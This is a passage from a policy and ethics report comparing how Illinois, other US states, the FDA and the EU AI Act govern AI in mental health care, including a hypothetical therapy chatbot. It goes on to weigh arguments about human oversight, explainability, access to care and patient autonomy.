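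## Laws that require human control: Illinois, the US device regulator and the European Union

The Danish respondents cared most about having a physician responsible for the decision. Lawmakers and regulators also emphasize human control but disagree about what it should involve. Illinois lets only licensed people provide therapy. The FDA exempts some software from federal device rules if a clinician can check the basis of its advice. The European Union (EU) will require companies to design high-risk AI so that people can oversee it.

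The differences are easier to see with a hypothetical product, a generative chatbot that treats adults with depression between weekly therapy sessions. The therapist receives summaries of the conversations, and an alert if a patient seems suicidal.

### Illinois and other American states

The Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* took effect in August 2025. It reserves therapy for licensed professionals and limits how they use AI:

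| Use of AI | Rule for the professional |
|---|---|
| Scheduling, billing and messages about logistics | Allowed |
| Keeping records and therapy notes, or finding referrals | Allowed, but needs the patient's written consent if the session is recorded or transcribed |
| Analysing anonymised data on clients' progress | Allowed, subject to the professional's review |
| Recommending treatment or drafting treatment plans | Banned unless the professional reviews and approves the result |
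| Making independent therapeutic decisions | Banned |
| Communicating with clients therapeutically | Banned |
| Detecting emotions or mental states | Banned |

The professional keeps full responsibility for whatever the software produces. Before consenting, a patient must be told in writing that the professional will use AI and for what purpose. Clicking "accept" on general terms of use doesn't count as consent. The state can fine a person or company up to $10,000 per violation, depending on the degree of harm and the circumstances.

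The imagined chatbot talks with patients about their distress, so it would be illegal in Illinois even if its results were as good as Therabot's and staff monitored every conversation. The Act relies entirely on human control. It sets no standard of accuracy and does not require explanations.

Read literally, parts of the Illinois law have odd results. A therapist may not let AI detect mental states, so she couldn't use software that warns her when a client's messages sound suicidal. The law's definition of a licensed professional also leaves out physicians, which would stop psychiatrists from providing therapy at all. The legislature can hardly have intended that, but the omission makes it unclear which of the limits on AI apply to psychiatrists.

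The Act may not cover general chatbots, because it exempts self-help materials that don't claim to offer therapy and defines therapeutic communication as something that happens in a clinical or professional setting. Its ban and its protection arguably don't apply when someone at home tells ChatGPT about her depression. The Act therefore most heavily restricts products that present themselves as treatment, including those that involve clinicians.

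Other states have different rules. Nevada's 2025 law bars companies from offering AI programmed to do what would count as mental health care if a person did it, and from claiming that their AI can provide such care. Fines can reach $15,000 per violation. In 2026, Tennessee passed a narrower law that bars companies from advertising an AI system as a qualified mental health professional.

Utah, which also hosts the AI prescribing pilots, relies mainly on transparency. Under a 2025 law, a mental health chatbot must disclose that it is AI, and its operator may not sell users' identifiable health information. A company gains some legal protection if it files a policy showing, among other things, that licensed therapists helped develop the chatbot. The imagined product could operate there without a therapist reading anything.

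There is little evidence about what these laws have achieved. No fine under the Illinois Act appears to be public, and nobody seems to have measured whether the Act changed how many people get therapy or come to harm. The Associated Press reported in September 2025 that some apps had blocked users in states with bans, while others had changed nothing because they were waiting for legal clarity. A blocked user who finds a therapist is probably better off, but one who turns to a general chatbot may have lost a product with better safeguards.

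### When an explanation exempts software from review

American device law gives explainability an unusual role, because it can decide whether the FDA reviews a product at all. In 2016 Congress removed some decision support from the legal definition of a medical device. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a guidance document, explains how the agency interprets the exemption. Software qualifies only if it meets all four of these criteria:

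1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals such as heart tracings.
2. It works with medical information, such as patient records, published studies and treatment guidelines.
3. It makes recommendations to a health professional and does not replace or direct that person's judgement.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that she doesn't rely primarily on the software.

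Two of the agency's examples show how much the fourth criterion matters. In the first, software searches a database of clinical studies to rank approved chemotherapy drugs. It is exempt because it gives the doctor the full study reports, identifies the studies that best match the patient and explains the ranking. In the second, software ranks depression treatments in much the same way and might be just as accurate, but it is a device because it doesn't supply the full reports or identify the best-matching studies.

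The agency recommends a plain-language account of the inputs, the general method, the data behind it and the validation results, along with any information missing for the patient. The guidance doesn't require an interpretable model. Its recommendation applies "regardless of the complexity of the software", so a well-documented black box could perhaps qualify. But in another example, mammography software doesn't qualify, partly because the doctor can't see which variables most influenced its recommendation.

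A developer might try to meet that last requirement with a post-hoc list of variables. In the antidepressant experiment, such explanations did not protect clinicians from wrong advice. A product could therefore avoid review by giving an explanation that doesn't help clinicians catch its mistakes. The exemption also nearly reverses London's preference for testing over explanation, because it lets a well-explained tool reach clinics without the agency checking its accuracy.

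The FDA takes automation bias into account, including failures to act because the software gave no prompt, and recognises that urgency makes it worse. Software for urgent decisions therefore fails the fourth criterion, because a clinician is unlikely to have time to check its advice. The same argument could apply to many decisions that aren't urgent, since the primary care clinicians who tried the antidepressant prototype also had no time to judge its predictions. The agency suggests that some developers may need to test whether users can review the advice, but the exemption depends on whether the software is intended to make that review possible, not on whether clinicians do it.

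Before the January 2026 version of the guidance, exempt software could offer only a list of treatments, according to the law firm Hooper Lundy. The agency now won't enforce device rules against software that gives a single recommendation, provided that only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. A single recommendation is quicker to use than a list, but it doesn't remind the clinician that there are alternatives and is probably easier to accept without thinking.

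Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the agency also moved the limit on urgent decisions from the third criterion to the fourth, with the same practical effect, and still didn't define "time-critical". In the examples, software that predicts a patient's future risk of heart disease from familiar measurements can avoid enforcement, but software that predicts a cardiovascular event in the next 24 hours can't. By analogy, a score for suicide risk over the coming year might escape review if clinicians could check its basis, but a score for suicide risk tonight would not.

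The imagined chatbot could not be exempted from device regulation by explaining its recommendations, because software that makes recommendations to patients is a device. Its maker might still avoid review by selling it as a wellness product and not claiming that it treats depression. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer quoted by MedTech Dive, describes most generative AI tools now on the market as "dancing around the FDA-regulated space".

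### How the FDA might test generative devices

In November 2025 the agency asked its Digital Health Advisory Committee about generative AI devices for mental health. Hogan Lovells' *FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee weighs guardrails for generative AI* describes a discussion ranging from therapy chatbots to diagnostic tools. One of the agency's examples, a prescription chatbot for adults with depression, closely resembled the imagined product. The agency then asked how the risks would change if the chatbot were available without a prescription or if children used it.

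Some speakers were more worried about products the agency doesn't oversee. William Agnew, who studies AI ethics at Carnegie Mellon University, cited a survey in which nearly a quarter of people who used language models had used one for mental health. The agency has since added guidance on clinical evidence for digital mental health devices to its list of work for the current fiscal year, according to MedTech Dive.

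In August 2026 the FDA published a broader discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. The paper invites comments and sets no rules. It doesn't address whether the agency would need new legal powers to carry out its ideas.

The paper rates risk on two scales. The first, as Lenz (2026) describes it in *Regulating a Moving Target*, runs from software that only informs, to software that directs a user towards an action, to software that acts under a clinician's supervision, and finally to software that acts by itself. The second measures the harm that could follow if someone relied on a wrong output. A chatbot that helps a patient plan her week would rate lower than one that helps her decide whether to go to hospital tonight.

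Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) picks out several details that matter for a therapy chatbot:

- Adding "talk to your doctor" does not make advice less directive.
- Software for patients may rate as riskier, because patients can't check what it tells them.
- Testers should follow realistic conversations over many turns, since a chat that begins with information can drift into directing what the user does.
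- Sending everyone to the emergency department counts as a failure, as does missing an emergency.

The third point addresses the problem OpenAI reported with ChatGPT, whose safeguards could weaken in long conversations. The fourth would discourage a developer from reaching 100% sensitivity by escalating everyone.

The proposed tests are modelled on how doctors qualify. The finished product would first undergo standard tests of its safety, clinical knowledge and reliability. Developers would then confirm the results in more realistic conditions. They could test the software on past cases, run it unseen alongside normal care, have actors play patients, ask clinicians to judge its handling of real cases, or carry out a prospective study, though not every product would need one.

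This approach is much closer to London's than the decision-support exemption is. Levy Friedman told MedTech Dive that it is becoming impossible to see fully "under the hood" of a generative model. The agency would judge such a product mainly by how it behaves. Both policies may be reasonable, because a doctor can read a study behind a drug ranking but nobody can read the reasons for each sentence a language model writes. Under the two policies together, though, the agency would test the tools people understand least and often leave the others untested.

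The paper also raises the possibility of approving products on weaker evidence if companies monitor them more closely afterwards. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) lists repeated benchmark tests and periodic clinician reviews of a sample of cases among the options. Innolitics, a consultancy that sells regulatory services to device companies, strongly supports this approach. It argues that a study before launch tests one frozen version of the software, while monitoring can catch problems nobody predicted. But monitoring catches those problems only after a patient has encountered them, and small samples can miss them, as they can in Utah's prescribing pilots. Lenz adds that the agency has offered this approach before but has been reluctant to follow it in practice.

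### Who should answer for errors

The discussion paper drew more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports the two risk scales but asks for refinements, and warns that a badly calibrated system could delay patients' access to useful tools. The American Medical Association (AMA) has also called for oversight based on risk.

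Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, reports that groups representing care providers want technology companies to be responsible for the safety and performance of these devices, because the makers are best placed to evaluate them. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, similarly told MedTech Dive that vendors should keep their products from getting worse over time, but said "that's not always happening".

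The providers have a strong case on performance, because a therapist can't run a thousand test conversations and may not know that the company recently changed the language model. Many products also run on a model that another company built. The FDA has suggested that model makers could file confidential information about their models with the agency. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) notes that the company selling the device would still have to show that it is safe and effective.

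Responsibility for how the product performs is separate from responsibility for the patient. It makes little sense to blame the developer when a therapist ignores the chatbot's working alert, or to blame the therapist when the alert never arrives. State courts mostly decide who pays for an injury, so the FDA couldn't settle the whole question of responsibility even if it agreed with the providers.

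### A supervised route to patients before approval

The FDA already lets a few companies treat patients with products it has not yet authorised. The FDA's *TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* describes the scheme, which accompanies a new way for Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older Americans, to pay for the care of long-term conditions. The conditions covered include depression and anxiety. The agency expects to choose up to about ten manufacturers in each of four clinical areas. While a company collects data, the agency can agree not to enforce the authorisation requirement, and possibly rules on informed consent and ethical review. The company should eventually apply for authorisation in the normal way.

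Devices in the pilot must support clinician-supervised outpatient care and must not pose a potentially serious risk to patients. MedTech Dive reports that two of the first four companies work in mental health. SonderMind offers an app for use alongside therapy or medication, and excludes people with suicidal thoughts, mania, psychosis or post-traumatic stress disorder. Limbic's service, Unpacked, is closer to the imagined chatbot. Its AI voice agent gives patients 20-minute sessions of cognitive behavioural therapy by telephone.

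According to Fierce Healthcare's *Limbic selected to FDA pilot, will test voice AI therapy*, a clinician remains responsible for each patient, reviews progress and session content, receives safety alerts in real time and can take over. Ross Harper, who runs Limbic, says the arrangement lets the company "massively increase" the number of patients it can support. The pilot could show how a therapy chatbot performs under the sort of supervision a real service can provide, which the Therabot trial couldn't. It will be less informative about suicidal patients if companies exclude them.

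Whether the FDA has authorised any generative AI through its ordinary route depends on the definition. A government spokesperson told MedTech Dive in September 2026 that the agency had authorised more than 1,500 devices with AI but none with generative AI. Innolitics, however, points to an UpDoc product cleared in December 2025, which uses a language model for the conversation and a fixed protocol for the clinical decisions. A therapy chatbot can't easily separate the two, because much of the treatment is the conversation.

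### What the European Union will require

The EU's AI Act regulates a system according to its risk. AI that is a medical device counts as high-risk if an independent body has to assess it before sale, as is the case for most software that guides diagnosis or treatment. The imagined chatbot would probably be high-risk. An annex to the Act lists other high-risk uses, including sorting emergency calls and deciding how urgently patients need emergency care.

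Article 13, on transparency, requires the provider to design the system so that the deployer, here the clinic, can interpret its output. The instructions must state what the system is for, how accurate it is and by which measures, what foreseeable risks it carries and how people should oversee it. Where appropriate, they must also cover performance for particular groups of patients. A clinic that bought the chatbot should therefore learn how often its suicide alert misses a case. OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish this figure for their own detectors.

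Article 14 deals with human control. To the extent that is appropriate and proportionate, the system must enable the people who oversee it to:

- understand its abilities and limits, and notice when something goes wrong
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure

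Under Article 26, the clinic must assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A provider that breaks its duties for high-risk systems can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher for a large company.

These powers suit a risk score better than a chatbot. A psychiatrist can disregard a score before it affects anyone, but a therapist can't override a chatbot's reply after her patient has read it, although she can stop the chatbot before it sends another. Awareness of automation bias is also a modest aim, because people who know about a bias can still have it. The Act doesn't require evidence that overseers catch errors.

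Patients gain less from the Act than the clinic does. Article 86 gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the role an AI system played in a decision that significantly affects them, but it applies only to the uses listed in the annex, not to systems that are high-risk because they are medical devices. A person whose emergency call received low priority could use this right, but a patient whose antidepressant came from a software ranking generally couldn't, nor could a user of the imagined chatbot. Even where the right applies, the explanation covers the system's role and the main elements of the decision, so it may not show why the model gave a particular output. Article 50 separately requires providers to tell people that they are talking to an AI system unless this is obvious.

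Most of these duties are not yet in force. The rules for listed high-risk uses were due to apply in August 2026, and those for AI in products such as medical devices a year later. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and amendments agreed in 2026 moved the dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Article 86 depends on the same classification of systems, so it will probably have little effect before then. In December 2025 the Commission also proposed that the high-risk duties no longer apply directly to medical devices, which already have their own safety law. Device rules would then largely govern human oversight of the imagined chatbot.

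### One chatbot under three sets of rules

| | Illinois | FDA | EU, once the duties apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| May the chatbot treat patients? | No | Yes, with authorisation or a place in the pilot | Yes, after assessment as a medical device |
| What must a person do? | Conduct the therapy | Supervise care in the pilot; otherwise it depends on the product | Oversee the chatbot, with the power to override or stop it |
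| What must the maker show? | Nothing, because no evidence would make it legal | Safety and effectiveness, which pilot companies can show later | Safety, performance and a design that allows oversight |
| What explanation does the patient get? | None | No general right to one | None under Article 86 |

Illinois forgoes any benefit a therapy chatbot might bring so that a person always conducts the treatment. The FDA and the EU would accept the chatbot if it performed well enough, but EU law specifies the overseer's powers, while the FDA could decide how much supervision each product needs. None of the three gives patients a way to find out why the chatbot told them something.

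The rules can also conflict. A company in the FDA's pilot would be subject to the Illinois ban if it treated patients there, unless federal law overrides the state's. No court seems to have decided that question for this kind of product.

### Whether required oversight is real

A law can require a person to oversee software without ensuring that she has time to do it. Suppose a clinician spends 30 hours a week reviewing 20-minute sessions like Limbic's. She can cover 90 sessions if she listens to each in full, 360 if she spends five minutes on each, and 1,800 if she spends one minute on a summary of each. A company could describe all three arrangements as clinician oversight, though in the last she would see almost nothing beyond the software's summary. Neither Article 14 nor the FDA's published description of its pilot limits the number of patients per clinician.

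In a 2022 article, Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, reviewed 41 policies that call for human oversight. He concluded that people mostly can't do what these policies expect of them, and that the policies make faulty algorithms look acceptable. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish had earlier called the human operator a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, but the operator absorbs the blame and so protects the technology and its maker. The Illinois rule that a professional is fully responsible for an AI tool's output could have this effect if the tool makes errors that the professional cannot practically notice.

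The usual reply is that somebody has to be answerable. A patient can complain to a licensing board about a therapist, question her in court and ask her to reconsider, but can do none of this with a chatbot, and a distant company may be hard to reach. The Danish survey found that many people want a person who is answerable. A clinician who knows she will have to justify a decision may also make it more carefully.

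This is a good argument for naming a responsible person, but it doesn't show that the person will prevent errors. It also applies only if that person had a real chance to act. Holding a therapist responsible for ignoring an alert could improve care, but if the software never sent one, punishing her would not make the next patient safer and would weaken the developer's reason to fix the detector.

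A court may treat a decision as automated even if a person formally makes it. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice considered a German credit agency whose scores lenders used to decide on loans. Data protection law restricts decisions made solely by automated means, and the agency argued that the lenders made the decisions. The court held that producing the score was an automated decision if the lender relied on it heavily. The case was not about health care, but similar reasoning could apply to a clinic whose staff almost always accept a risk score.

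Green proposes that agencies should have to show that human oversight works before relying on it. For the imagined chatbot, a regulator could require the same planted-error test that would suit Utah's reviewers, run at the caseload the company plans for its clinicians. The result would show whether the therapist could prevent the harm the law holds her responsible for.

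## Which trade-offs are acceptable in mental health care: the arguments compared

A planted-error test could measure how many of a chatbot's mistakes a therapist catches, but a regulator would still have to decide how many missed mistakes to accept, and whether a patient should have to accept a decision that nobody can explain to her. The general dispute over black-box AI in medicine doesn't settle these questions for psychiatry, where a patient who disagrees with her doctor may lose the right to leave. Several arguments address mental health specifically, and they conflict in places.

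### Reasons for people facing detention or disbelief

1. A person who may lose her liberty, or whose account of her own mind a clinician rejects, has a right to reasons that she can understand and dispute.
2. An opaque output gives her no such reasons.
3. Therefore, clinicians should not rely on an opaque output to detain her or to override her account.

*“Just” accuracy?* (2022) defends a similar view about who gets scarce medical resources, arguing that a fair procedure requires explanations. The point about credibility comes from McCradden, Hui and Buchman (2022), in *Evidence, ethics and the promise of artificial intelligence in psychiatry*. They worry about testimonial injustice, the philosopher Miranda Fricker's term for giving a speaker less credibility than she deserves because of prejudice.

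Two of their invented cases show how this could happen. In one, a woman asks a psychiatric emergency department for help with suicidal thoughts. A model rates her low-risk because of an old diagnosis of borderline personality disorder, and staff refer her back to her outpatient clinic. In the other, a man has agreed to let an app scan his social media and alert his psychiatrist. After a day of bad news, he shares an article with a joke about jumping off the balcony. He tells the psychiatrist he isn't suicidal, but the psychiatrist applies for a compulsory evaluation.

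Psychiatric patients are in a weak position to object. In *First-person disavowals of digital phenotyping and epistemic injustice in psychiatry*, Slack and Barclay (2023) point out that clinicians often treat disagreement as part of the illness. According to *Epistemic injustice in psychiatry* (2017), some patients hide psychotic symptoms for fear of detention, and a psychiatrist may then take any disclosure as a sign that the illness is severe.

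Slack and Barclay discuss digital phenotyping, which infers a person's mental state from phone and sensor data. They cite a small study in which unusual patterns of movement, calls and other data predicted relapse in schizophrenia with 89% sensitivity and 75% specificity. If 5% of patients relapse in the period an alert covers, the positive predictive value (PPV) is about 16%. About five in six alerts would therefore be wrong, even before a clinician gives any weight to a patient's denial that she is relapsing. A false alert could occur, for example, because a patient moved less after breaking her leg.

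Clinicians have reason to doubt some denials of suicidal thoughts, since most veterans who died by suicide had screened negative for them. Slack and Barclay don't claim that the patient's account should always take priority.

*Ethics of AI in Medicine* (2024) offers a different objection, that patients need a justification (evidence that a treatment will do them good) rather than an explanation of how it works. This is a good reply for a drug that a patient can refuse, but it is weaker for detention, because evidence that a model is usually right doesn't explain why a particular patient must stay. But the clinician can supply those reasons from an examination, without knowing how the model works. The argument therefore supports a narrower rule, that an opaque score may prompt someone to talk to a patient, but the grounds for detaining her must hold up without the score. REACH VET's phone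 calls would satisfy this rule.

The case of the man with the balcony joke shows that explainability isn't enough. Everyone could see which post had set off the alert, and the psychiatrist still didn't believe him. Clinicians also may not use a model as intended. Danish researchers have trained a model on more than 1,800 predictors to identify patients at risk of involuntary admission. They hope to prevent these admissions, but the same risk score could make a doctor quicker to detain someone.

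The harm done by a needless detention is hard to measure. *Groundbreaking Analysis Upends Our Understanding of Psychiatric Holds* explains that researchers cannot ethically detain people at random, and that the people doctors detain already differ from those they don't. In 2025 the economist Natalia Emanuel and colleagues avoided both problems by comparing people in one Pennsylvania county who happened to see doctors more inclined to detain with those who saw doctors less inclined to. Among people whom some doctors would detain and others would not, detention nearly doubled the risk of death by suicide or overdose over the next three months. If that holds elsewhere, a false alarm that leads to detention could cause the kind of death that detention is meant to prevent.

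### Diagnoses that rest on judgement

1. A high accuracy score is only as good as the labels behind it.
2. Psychiatric diagnoses are judgements that no independent test can confirm.
3. Therefore, accuracy at predicting a psychiatric diagnosis is weaker evidence than the same accuracy in radiology.

Van Oosterzee (2024), in *AI and mental health*, calls models that learn from clinicians' diagnoses "expert mimicry systems". If such a model found a real biological pattern that clinicians' labels only partly matched, its accuracy score would fall. One of her examples is a model that used brain scans to distinguish depressed people from healthy ones with 79% to 83% accuracy.

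*Detecting Neuroimaging Biomarkers for Psychiatric Disorders* (2016) gives a formula for how unreliable labels limit the score of a model that sorts people into two groups:

measured accuracy = κ × true accuracy + (1 − κ)/2

Kappa (κ) measures how far clinicians agree beyond chance, from 0 (chance) to 1 (perfect agreement). The article cites values of 0.46 to 0.56 for diagnoses made with the current American manual. If κ is 0.5, a model that was always right would match only 75% of the clinicians' diagnoses, and a model could score higher only by copying their mistakes. The brain-scan model may not have done this, because telling diagnosed patients from healthy volunteers is easier than ordinary diagnosis, so its labels were probably more reliable.

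The choice of labels also determines whose view of an illness the software learns. *Whose Truth Is Ground Truth?* (2026) compared depression models trained on providers' diagnoses with models trained on patients' questionnaire answers. The model trained on diagnoses had the best results overall, but one model trained on questionnaires had better sensitivity. Old mistakes can also end up in the training data. *Scaling injustice* (2026) describes a hypothetical patient with an undiagnosed dissociative disorder whose records call her "non-adherent" and then become part of the training data for software that flags high-risk patients.

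Explanations are also harder to check in psychiatry, which weakens the argument that the field should insist on them because it can't trust accuracy. McCradden and colleagues compare two explanations. If a heat map for a collapsed lung highlights the patient's shoulder, a doctor can see the error at once. If the explanation for a suicide-risk score is "history of suicidality", nobody can verify that this history explains the patient's present state. Van Oosterzee similarly argues that even if researchers could see which brain patterns a model had found, they couldn't yet tell whether those patterns were related to the disorder.

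She recommends predicting outcomes that clinicians can later verify, such as suicide attempts or the response to a drug. By this standard, the deaths used as labels in REACH VET are better than the treatment choices used in the Danish clinic's prototype, and SilverCloud's questionnaire scores are somewhere in between. Models with verifiable labels still need testing on new patients, which *Artificial intelligence in psychiatry* (2026) reports is rare in the field.

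### Making a model's workings and values visible

Dan Joyce and colleagues proposed in 2023 that psychiatric AI should be understandable to its users. They think this matters more in psychiatry because symptoms, diagnoses and causes are related only by probability, so a clinician can't easily tell from general knowledge whether an output makes sense. The term "explainability" also seemed to them too vague to be useful. They found 15 original studies of explainable AI in mental health. Only three of those that used brain imaging had evaluated how people might use the explanations, although studies of survey data did so more often.

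Their framework splits a model into two steps. The first, f, turns the inputs x into features, and the second, g, turns the features into an output:

y = g(f(x))

An understandable model must be both transparent and interpretable. It is *transparent* if its inputs and features match how clinicians think about them or have a clear clinical meaning, as "age" and "memory score" do, unlike an unlabelled number from deep inside a neural network. It is *interpretable* if users can follow the calculation in g, if its weights have a clinical meaning, or if users can change the inputs and see how the output responds.

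Joyce and colleagues recommend that researchers who use a black box to discover useful predictors then build a readable model from those predictors and test it on new patients. If the raw data are too complex for this, as with brain scans, they suggest using a black box to produce meaningful features, such as how abnormal each brain region looks, and a readable model to make the final prediction.

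The first recommendation would suit REACH VET 2.0, because VHA could use the ensemble to choose predictors for a new formula. The framework is less useful for generative chatbots, which have no small set of clinical features. Its standard for interpretability is also rather loose, because a black box with meaningful inputs could pass if users could move sliders and watch the output change. Those users might still miss an error like the one about asthma.

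Understanding how a model calculates its output doesn't explain why its developers built it that way. Holm argues in *Ethical trade-offs in AI for mental health* that no model is value-free and that developers should disclose the choices they made. His example is a model that predicts depression in general practice. The last column lists similar choices from the cases in earlier sections.

| Choice | In a depression model | In an earlier case |
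|---|---|---|
| Goal | Pay for software, or for better training of doctors | SilverCloud's team predicted outcomes instead of helping novices write messages |
| Data | A balanced dataset, or a larger one with fewer men | The pneumonia researchers had data only on hospital patients |
| Fairness | One threshold for everyone, or equal error rates for men and women | VHA removed race from REACH VET |
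| Explainability | A readable model, or a complex one that may be more accurate | VHA replaced its formula with an ensemble |
| Presentation | A yes or no, or a probability | SilverCloud put percentages in a drop-down menu |

There is no neutral way to choose a fairness standard. If depression is more common in women, a single threshold will usually produce different error rates for men and women. Equalizing them would require a separate threshold for each sex, so a man and a woman with the same estimated risk could get different results.

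Disclosure would let outsiders object to such choices, as journalists did to the race variable in REACH VET, but it wouldn't show which choice is right. Some developers may be open to disclosure. For *Developer Insights into Designing AI-Based Computer Perception Tools*, Guhan, Hurley and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 people who build tools that infer mental states from sensor data. Many wanted to tailor the tools to their users, but at least one warned that too much tailoring could introduce bias. Guhan and colleagues recommend that developers document how they make these decisions and set limits on them.

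### When the alternative is no care

1. Many people who could use an AI tool would otherwise get no care.
2. A clinician's review makes the tool more expensive, so it reaches fewer people.
3. Therefore, requiring review can do more harm than the errors it prevents.

People who support therapy chatbots mainly argue that the chatbots improve access to care, according to *Exploring the Ethical Challenges of Conversational AI in Mental Health Care* (2025). A student quoted in *Exploring Student Perceptions of Generative AI Therapists* (2026) said, "Some people may not be able to afford therapy."

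A rough calculation shows when the argument works. Suppose a service can treat 100 people if clinicians review the chatbot's conversations and 1,000 if they don't. Each person gains one unit of benefit on average. Without review, the chatbot seriously harms one user in 100. Reviewers prevent half of these harms, and each harm that occurs cancels H units of benefit.

- With review: 100 − 0.5H
- Without review: 1,000 − 10H

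Dropping the review is better unless one serious harm outweighs about 95 average benefits. Few people would give that much weight to a bad week after clumsy advice, but most would give it to a death. The case for dropping review is therefore much stronger for mild anxiety than for people at risk of suicide. It also depends on the rate of serious harm, which trials with 100 users can't measure. If that rate is 100 times lower, one serious harm would have to outweigh about 9,500 average benefits to justify keeping the review.

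The calculation also assumes that the other 900 people would get nothing. Many of them could now use a free general chatbot, so receiving no care is often the wrong baseline. Some companies have set themselves a higher standard. *Waiting for a digital therapist* (2023) notes that Woebot's website mentioned the absence of "appointments or waiting rooms", which invites comparison with a therapist rather than a self-help book.

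Cheap tools might also replace care that people already have. For example, comparing Tessa with no care would have been misleading, because the charity that offered it was about to close its own helpline. We can't tell from this one case how often tools replace existing care.

### Patients who differ from the typical user

The total in the calculation does not show who bears the errors. Garcia, Chua and Brah (2025), in *The Problem of Atypicality in LLM-Powered Psychiatry*, argue that the errors will mostly affect people whose illness changes how they interpret words. A language model tends to produce replies that are likely given its training data, and these suit people who understand language in the usual way. If someone types, "The cartel is after me. What should I do?", a typical reply might suggest calling the police or going into hiding. This is sensible advice for someone in real danger,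 but it could strengthen the delusions of a person with paranoid schizophrenia.

Teaching a text chatbot to recognise and correct false beliefs would not be enough. A psychiatrist might acknowledge how frightening a delusion is, gently question it or change the subject. The right choice depends on how much the patient trusts the psychiatrist and on signs such as facial expression, which the chatbot can't see.

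Garcia and colleagues consider two technical remedies. Better prompts could help, but a person in crisis is unlikely to write them. Developers could also train a model further on conversations with psychiatric patients, but those patients vary widely. One study they cite found 227 combinations of symptoms among people with major depression. Even a model trained for anxious, paranoid patients might tell one of them to call her partner because it has no information that a snowstorm has stranded him and that she is running out of medication. Constant monitoring might supply such details, but it would severely invade her privacy and could itself make a paranoid patient worse.

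The argument shows that some failures will remain, but not how common they will be. A model's likely reply depends on the whole conversation, so a user who mentions a diagnosis of schizophrenia may get a more careful answer. However, people who don't believe they are ill won't mention a diagnosis. Moore and colleagues' finding that models did worst on delusions fits this account. Generic replies are not unique to language models, though. *Expert and Interdisciplinary Analysis of AI-Driven Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (2025) found the same complaint about Wysa, which began as a scripted chatbot.

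Garcia and colleagues accept that the woman in the snowstorm couldn't have seen a therapist, and they propose certifying chatbots rather than banning them. Certification would have four phases: a closely supervised pilot with low-risk patients, trials in similar groups, wider use only where there is evidence, and continued monitoring that can lead to withdrawal. In Utah, a company advances after a set number of patients or requests. Under the four-phase proposal, it would need new evidence for each kind of patient, so a thousand good conversations with mildly anxious people would not justify using the chatbot with people who have psychosis.

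They respond to the worry that caution delays access by arguing that precautions should reflect how severe a harm is as well as how likely, and that early failures could damage trust in mental health services for years. Both points are reasonable, but people who get worse while they wait also suffer severe harm. The proposal is most convincing for groups in which nobody has measured the chatbot's errors.

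### A relationship and someone responsible

1. Therapy works largely through the relationship between patient and therapist.
2. Software can't take part in such a relationship or answer for its mistakes.
3. Therefore, a clinician should conduct therapy and remain responsible for it, with AI only in support.

Ruan, Hu and colleagues (2026) hold this view in *The augmented clinician as a framework for human-AI collaboration in mental healthcare*. They cite research identifying the therapeutic alliance, the working relationship between patient and therapist, as the most reliable predictor of success across types of therapy. They would prohibit autonomous therapy chatbots, and they regard explainability as "a prerequisite for safe deployment" rather than something to trade for accuracy.

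*Artificial intelligence-based psychotherapy* (2025) is more hopeful, arguing that AI can build an alliance too, helped by being available at any time. Users' ratings of Therabot fit this view. Ruan and colleagues reply that a one-sided bond with software is different from a relationship between two people. That is true, but it doesn't show which of the two helps patients recover. A chatbot might provide much of the benefit if patients mainly need to feel understood, but it might not if they need someone who understands them well enough to disagree. *Artificial intelligence (AI) in psychotherapy* (2025) gives the example of an anxious patient who can get reassurance at any hour and so never learns to live with uncertainty.

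Pierotti and Cremaschi (2026), in *Toward an epistemic grounding of clinical reasoning*, extend the argument to diagnosis. They think a psychologist has to form an explanation of the patient's difficulties from incomplete evidence, and that the psychologist's own emotional response to the patient may guide this process. They therefore hold that AI outputs should count only as provisional hypotheses. Unusually, they specify evidence that would weaken their position, namely controlled studies in which AI formed and revised explanations of individual patients as well as clinicians do. They also mention that clinical supervisors can contribute to an explanation without ever meeting the patient, which is awkward for their view.

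The claim about responsibility is separate and easier to defend. *Regulating AI in Mental Health* (2024) opens with a support bot's message telling a user that the bot will soon be available only in a paid version. A therapist has professional duties to patients that the bot lacked. But the law could require a company to give notice and help users find other care, without requiring a person to conduct every conversation.

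Ruan and colleagues also expect AI to free clinicians to spend more time with patients. Employers may prefer to give each clinician more patients instead, as Limbic hopes to do.

### The patient's control and the clinician's

1. A patient has an interest in deciding about her own care, whoever controls the software.
2. A clinician can use software against a patient's wishes.
3. Therefore, a clinician's approval can't replace the patient's consent.

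McCradden and colleagues give the example of a woman who has safely managed chronic pain with opioids for more than ten years. After surgery, a prescription database scores her as likely to become addicted, and her doctor refuses to prescribe them. The doctor can overrule the score, but the woman has no say in the decision. Some American states may also legally require doctors to consult such a database, which adds pressure to follow the score.

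Patient control matters more for some decisions than for others. McCradden (2021) points out in *When is accuracy off-target?*, a letter about the antidepressant experiment, that preferences don't determine whether someone has a disease but do help determine the right treatment. She asks whether a clinician has made an error by prescribing a cheaper drug because the patient can't afford the recommended one. PETRUSHKA builds patients' preferences into its ranking. SilverCloud's supporters kept predictions from patients, and one developer told Guhan and colleagues that data shown to patients shouldn't send them down "a rabbit hole of Googling". Most of the young Australians who tried Mia thought hiding such information was wrong.

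Adding a clinician can reduce a patient's control. A chatbot can't detain anyone, but a clinician who reads the patient's conversation with it may be able to start the detention process.

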